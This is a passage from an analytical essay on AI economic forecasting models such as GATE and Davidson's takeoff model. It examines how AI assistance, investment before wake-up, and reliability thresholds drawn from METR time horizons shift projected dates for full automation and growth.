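Assistance raises growth only while it is spreading or improving. If the 38% arrived over five years, it would add about four percentage points to annual growth before any increase in capital. Over ten years, it would add about two. This could make growth pass 20% a year sooner if automation already supplied most of the 20%, but assistance could not keep growth above 20% for long.

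A person who spends 15 minutes checking AI's work on a task that would have taken her an hour can be at most four times as fast. If AI made people four times as fast on half of all tasks, the quantity of labor would rise by 82%. Even if capital kept pace, this increase could sustain 20% growth for only about three years. An unlimited speedup on the same tasks could sustain it for less than ten years.

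After that, assisted labor grows only as fast as the number of people, which by default in *GATE* is 0.25% a year. Partial automation has a similar limit, since the remaining human tasks eventually stop output from rising, but the automated share can keep increasing until it reaches 100%. The *GATE* paper describes this as gradually making labor something an economy can accumulate, like machines. *GATE* then behaves like a model in which output is roughly proportional to past investment, and growth can continue without more people. Assistance can't produce this kind of growth because it is still limited by the number of people available to check the work.

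The lead in the earlier table also shrinks as automation advances, because fewer tasks are left for AI to assist with. Doubling people's speed on half of the remaining tasks is equivalent to 0.7 orders of magnitude of compute when AI has automated 10% of tasks, but less than 0.1 when it has automated 90%. Assistance can change the date of full automation only by changing how fast AI improves.

### Investment before wake-up

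The choice can move the forecast dates by changing when investment accelerates. In Davidson's model, this happens when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. At his best-guess ρ of −0.5, doubling people's speed on 29% of tasks would raise output as much as automating 6% of all tasks. Under the threshold rule, that assistance does not count toward the 6%.

Investors increased their spending on AI before the model's trigger was reached. Spending on AI data centers, hardware and networking rose from 0.7% of US GDP to 1.4% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. That is about $430 billion a year, given a US GDP of roughly $31 trillion. GATE's developers had estimated that major AI firms spent about $200 billion in 2024. The two figures don't cover exactly the same spending, but they suggest a doubling in under two years. Davidson expected the world's spending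 on AI chips to double about every three years after wake-up.

Wake-up should still be some way off according to the model's best-guess curve. The largest known training run in mid-2022 used about 3e24 operations. If the largest run grew by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, it would reach about 4e27 in effective terms by the end of 2026, or about 3e29 at Kwa's faster rate. Automating the first 1% of tasks requires about 1e30. Either the curve puts early automation too late, or companies are investing heavily before AI can do 6% of cognitive work alone. Davidson allows for the second possibility in a footnote, which says the money could come from AI companies' revenue or from investors impressed by demonstrations, but he did not model either source in detail.

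Earlier investment affects some dates more than others. Davidson's simplest calculation assumes a gap of four orders of magnitude, one of which companies can cross by putting a larger share of the world's chips into one training run. Human investment then takes about eight years to cross the gap. If companies have already used up that order of magnitude, AI reaches 20% of tasks about 2.5 years sooner but full automation arrives on the same date, so takeoff takes ten years instead of about eight.

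Chip research has a more lasting effect, because human and capital inputs to it grow by 17% a year after wake-up instead of 4%. If wake-up came three years early, annual chip research would eventually be about 48% higher. By Davidson's estimate of the returns to this research, that would eventually improve chips by another 0.85 orders of magnitude, equal to about two years of growth at the slowest rate.

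AI assistance explains only part of the investment. Subscriptions to coding assistants and other tools bring in revenue, but investors are also paying for automation they expect later. A modeler could use actual investment instead of the 6% rule to avoid having to decide why people invested.

### Faster research and a wider gap

Assistance also affects the dates by making researchers more productive. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The two growth models can convert such a gain into compute.

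In GATE's equations, doubling research spending makes software improve only about 10% faster, partly because the developers assume that money translates imperfectly into research labor. An AI assistant raises research labor directly, and doubling that labor makes software improve about 32% faster at first. This speedup fades as improvements get harder to find, by which time software is about 2.4 times as efficient as it would have been. Davidson's estimate of the returns to software research gives the same 2.4-fold gain, which is 0.38 orders of magnitude, or about a year of growth at the slowest rate.

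The same calculation gives a much larger figure for chips. In Davidson's fitted model, each doubling of cumulative research spending on hardware leads to about five doublings in computing per dollar, or 1.5 orders of magnitude. But permanently doubling annual research doubles the cumulative total only slowly, taking about 14 years to get halfway at the 5% growth rate he gives for recent years. AI help for chip designers could therefore greatly change forecasts for the 2040s while barely affecting those for 2030.

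Davidson found that if the requirement for full automation stays fixed, a wider FLOP gap brings full automation sooner but makes takeoff slower. With a wider gap, AI starts automating research with less compute, so it has longer to speed up its own development. Assistance also provides early help, but in a simplified calculation its effects differ from those of a wider gap.

Suppose full automation is eight orders of magnitude away and human effort alone covers half an order of magnitude a year. The share of research that AI has automated, f, rises evenly from zero to 100% over that distance, and progress is 1/(1 − f) times as fast as with human effort alone. The last row also assumes that AI assistance makes progress 25% faster throughout, which would require assistance to keep improving.

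| Case | Years until automation starts | Years from start to full automation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 4, no assistance | 8.0 | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| Gap of 6, no assistance | 4.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Gap of 4, with assistance | 6.4 | 3.2 | 9.6 |

Widening the gap and adding assistance each bring full automation forward by about two years, but the wider gap lengthens takeoff by half, while assistance shortens it by a fifth. The AI Futures Model and METR's simpler model convert the present speedup into a share of automated tasks, which has much the same effect as widening the gap at its lower end. A model that does this could get the date of full automation about right and still make takeoff look too slow.

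Davidson's published dates show how much early help from AI can matter. With a requirement of about 1e33 FLOP and a gap of three orders of magnitude, his best-guess model reaches full automation in 2038, five years before Cotra's framework. With 1e36 FLOP and a gap of four, it reaches full automation in 2044, six years before Cotra's. With 1e39 FLOP and a gap of six, the date is 2050 in his model and 2062 in Cotra's, a difference of 12 years, though his table lists it as eight. The requirement and the gap both change from row to row, so the table does not isolate the effect of the gap.

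### Counting assisted tasks as automated

Because of the effects described so far, forecasts that ignore assistance give dates that are too late. The dates will be too early if a modeler uses evidence about assisted work to estimate how much AI has already automated.

The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) classified 77% of the requests that businesses' own software sent to Claude as automation and 12% as augmentation. On Claude.ai, where people type their requests, the split was nearly even. Automation was the more common pattern for 97% of tasks in the business data, compared with 47% on Claude.ai.

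The categories describe how the work is divided during the exchange. If a business's software sent Claude a whole contract to translate and a translator then spent six hours correcting the result, the exchange would count as automation, although the translator is doing assisted labor. The 77% is also a share of requests to Claude, so it leaves out the work nobody sends to it.

A survey of 1,106 employed US adults by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos comes closer to measuring replacement. One in five workers said AI now does work they used to give to a coworker or contractor. Checking the AI's work may take no longer than checking the other person's did. But the figure counts workers, so someone who delegates one small task a month counts as much as someone who delegates most of the job.

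Counting assisted tasks as automated could cause a large error in GATE. If AI doubles people's speed on half of all tasks and a modeler records those tasks as automated, the model's automated share is 50 percentage points too high. That corresponds to 3.3 orders of magnitude of compute, or three to eight years at the growth rates used earlier. The error in output is smaller, because the assistance raises output as much as automating 12% of tasks would. The remaining 38 points correspond to 2.5 orders of magnitude, about three times the error from ignoring the assistance.

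### How reliable AI has to be

Modelers also have to decide how often AI must succeed at a task before they count it as automated. METR's time horizons show how much this choice matters for software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time.

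*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's time horizons for GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 5.5. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A factor of 5.5 is about 2.5 doublings, so at that rate AI would reach 80% reliability on a task of a given length roughly nine months after it reached 50%.

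METR fits a logistic curve to success rates, and extending GPT-5's curve gives the delay that each stricter standard adds to the forecast. The last column uses the 89-day doubling time that METR (2026) calculated in January for the period since 2024.

| Required success rate | 50% horizon divided by horizon at this rate | Delay after 50%, doubling every 3.6 months | Delay after 50%, doubling every 89 days |
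|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.5 | 9 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 15 | 14 months | 11 months |
| 97% | 71 | 22 months | 18 months |
| 99% | 280 | 29 months | 24 months |

In the earlier example of a 60-minute task, a perfect checker saved time once AI succeeded more than 25% of the time. A checker who misses some errors could stop checking at about 97%. On these figures, AI would take about 29 months to get from 25% to 97% on a software task of a given length, and the threshold rule would count none of its help during that time. Raising the standard therefore makes automation dates later and increases the amount of assistance a model leaves out.

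The figures for 97% and 99% are much less secure than the one for 80%. METR does not report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. GPT-5's extrapolated 97% horizon is just under two minutes, so the calculation depends on the curve across a range where it is nearly flat. Newer models have much longer horizons, and their ratios may differ.

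Errors in the absolute horizons matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that moved the 50% and 80% horizons by the same factor would leave the delay between them unchanged, and a 10% change in the doubling time would change the nine-month delay by less than a month.

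How much an AI with a 50% success rate helps people also depends on how its failures are spread across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose checking takes a quarter as long as doing the task. If people can't tell which tasks are in which group, they check everything and work 1.33 times as fast as without AI. If they know which tasks GPT-5 always completes and which it always fails, they can accept the completed ones unchecked, do the failed ones themselves and check only the rest, which makes them 1.71 times as fast. In that case the threshold rule would be correct for two-thirds of the tasks.

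Measuring AI on real work seems to push the forecast date for automation back further than requiring a higher success rate does. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from inside AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. If real-work horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would be 18 or 19 months behind the extrapolations. Naam finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew considerably more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026, so the delay may be longer. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work and that people in their own jobs know much more of the context.

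Outside software, the choice of standard can move dates by years. At the pace Mertens and colleagues estimate for text-based work, with failures halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years, going from 80% to 97% success would take six to eight years, compared with about 13 months in the software table. They project that AI will complete most text-based tasks with 88% to 97% success by 2030, at barely sufficient quality. People could stop checking much of this work around then if success reaches 97%, but at 88% about one result in eight would still fail, and a model with a 97% threshold would count almost none of the work as automated.

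### GATE's forecast for 2027

Potlogea and Ho considered GATE's default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 implausible when they discussed it in 2025, and nothing since has made it look more likely. The world economy has been growing at about 3% a year, the rate GATE's developers used to update the World Bank's 2023 figure. Growth of 23% would add about $25 trillion to a $110 trillion economy in one year. Official statistics may miss some of AI's contribution, but Epoch AI estimates that this omission lowers measured US growth by only about 0.3 percentage points.

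Adding assistance would make GATE's forecast worse, because it would raise output in a run that already has far too much growth. The miss therefore can't be evidence that GATE's main problem is leaving assistance out. Assistance also couldn't plausibly supply 23% growth by itself, because people would have to go from having no AI help to working almost twice as fast on half of all tasks within a year.

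But the miss doesn't show that assistance is unimportant or that the threshold rule is correct, because the default run assumes far more computing power than the real economy has bought. It assumes an investment of $25 trillion in AI in 2025, more than fifty times the annual rate of US spending on AI infrastructure in early 2026. Adding investor uncertainty and weaker incentives for research lowers the planner's investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above what anyone has spent. Growth of 3% with much less computing power is very weak evidence of what share of tasks AI could do with more.

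Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons for the difference in investment, including fear of regulation or taxes, doubts about the cost of robots, and investors' tendency to follow one another. They also allow that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. One such flaw could be that it leaves out the slow work of finding and correcting AI's errors, since a company that has to pay people to do this gets less from each chip than GATE assumes.

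A more useful test would run GATE with the investment that companies actually made and compare its output with the real economy's. The modeler would first have to add ordinary technological progress. GATE holds general productivity constant and its population grows by 0.25% a year, so without AI it would not reproduce normal growth for long. If AI assistance added half a percentage point to growth in 2027, the effect would be hard to distinguish from the progress the model omits. Epoch AI also warns that its solver can produce errors for some parameter values, and advises users to change the settings slightly and check whether a surprising result persists. Anyone who adds an assistance term would need to do this too, because modest speedups move the dates by only a few months.
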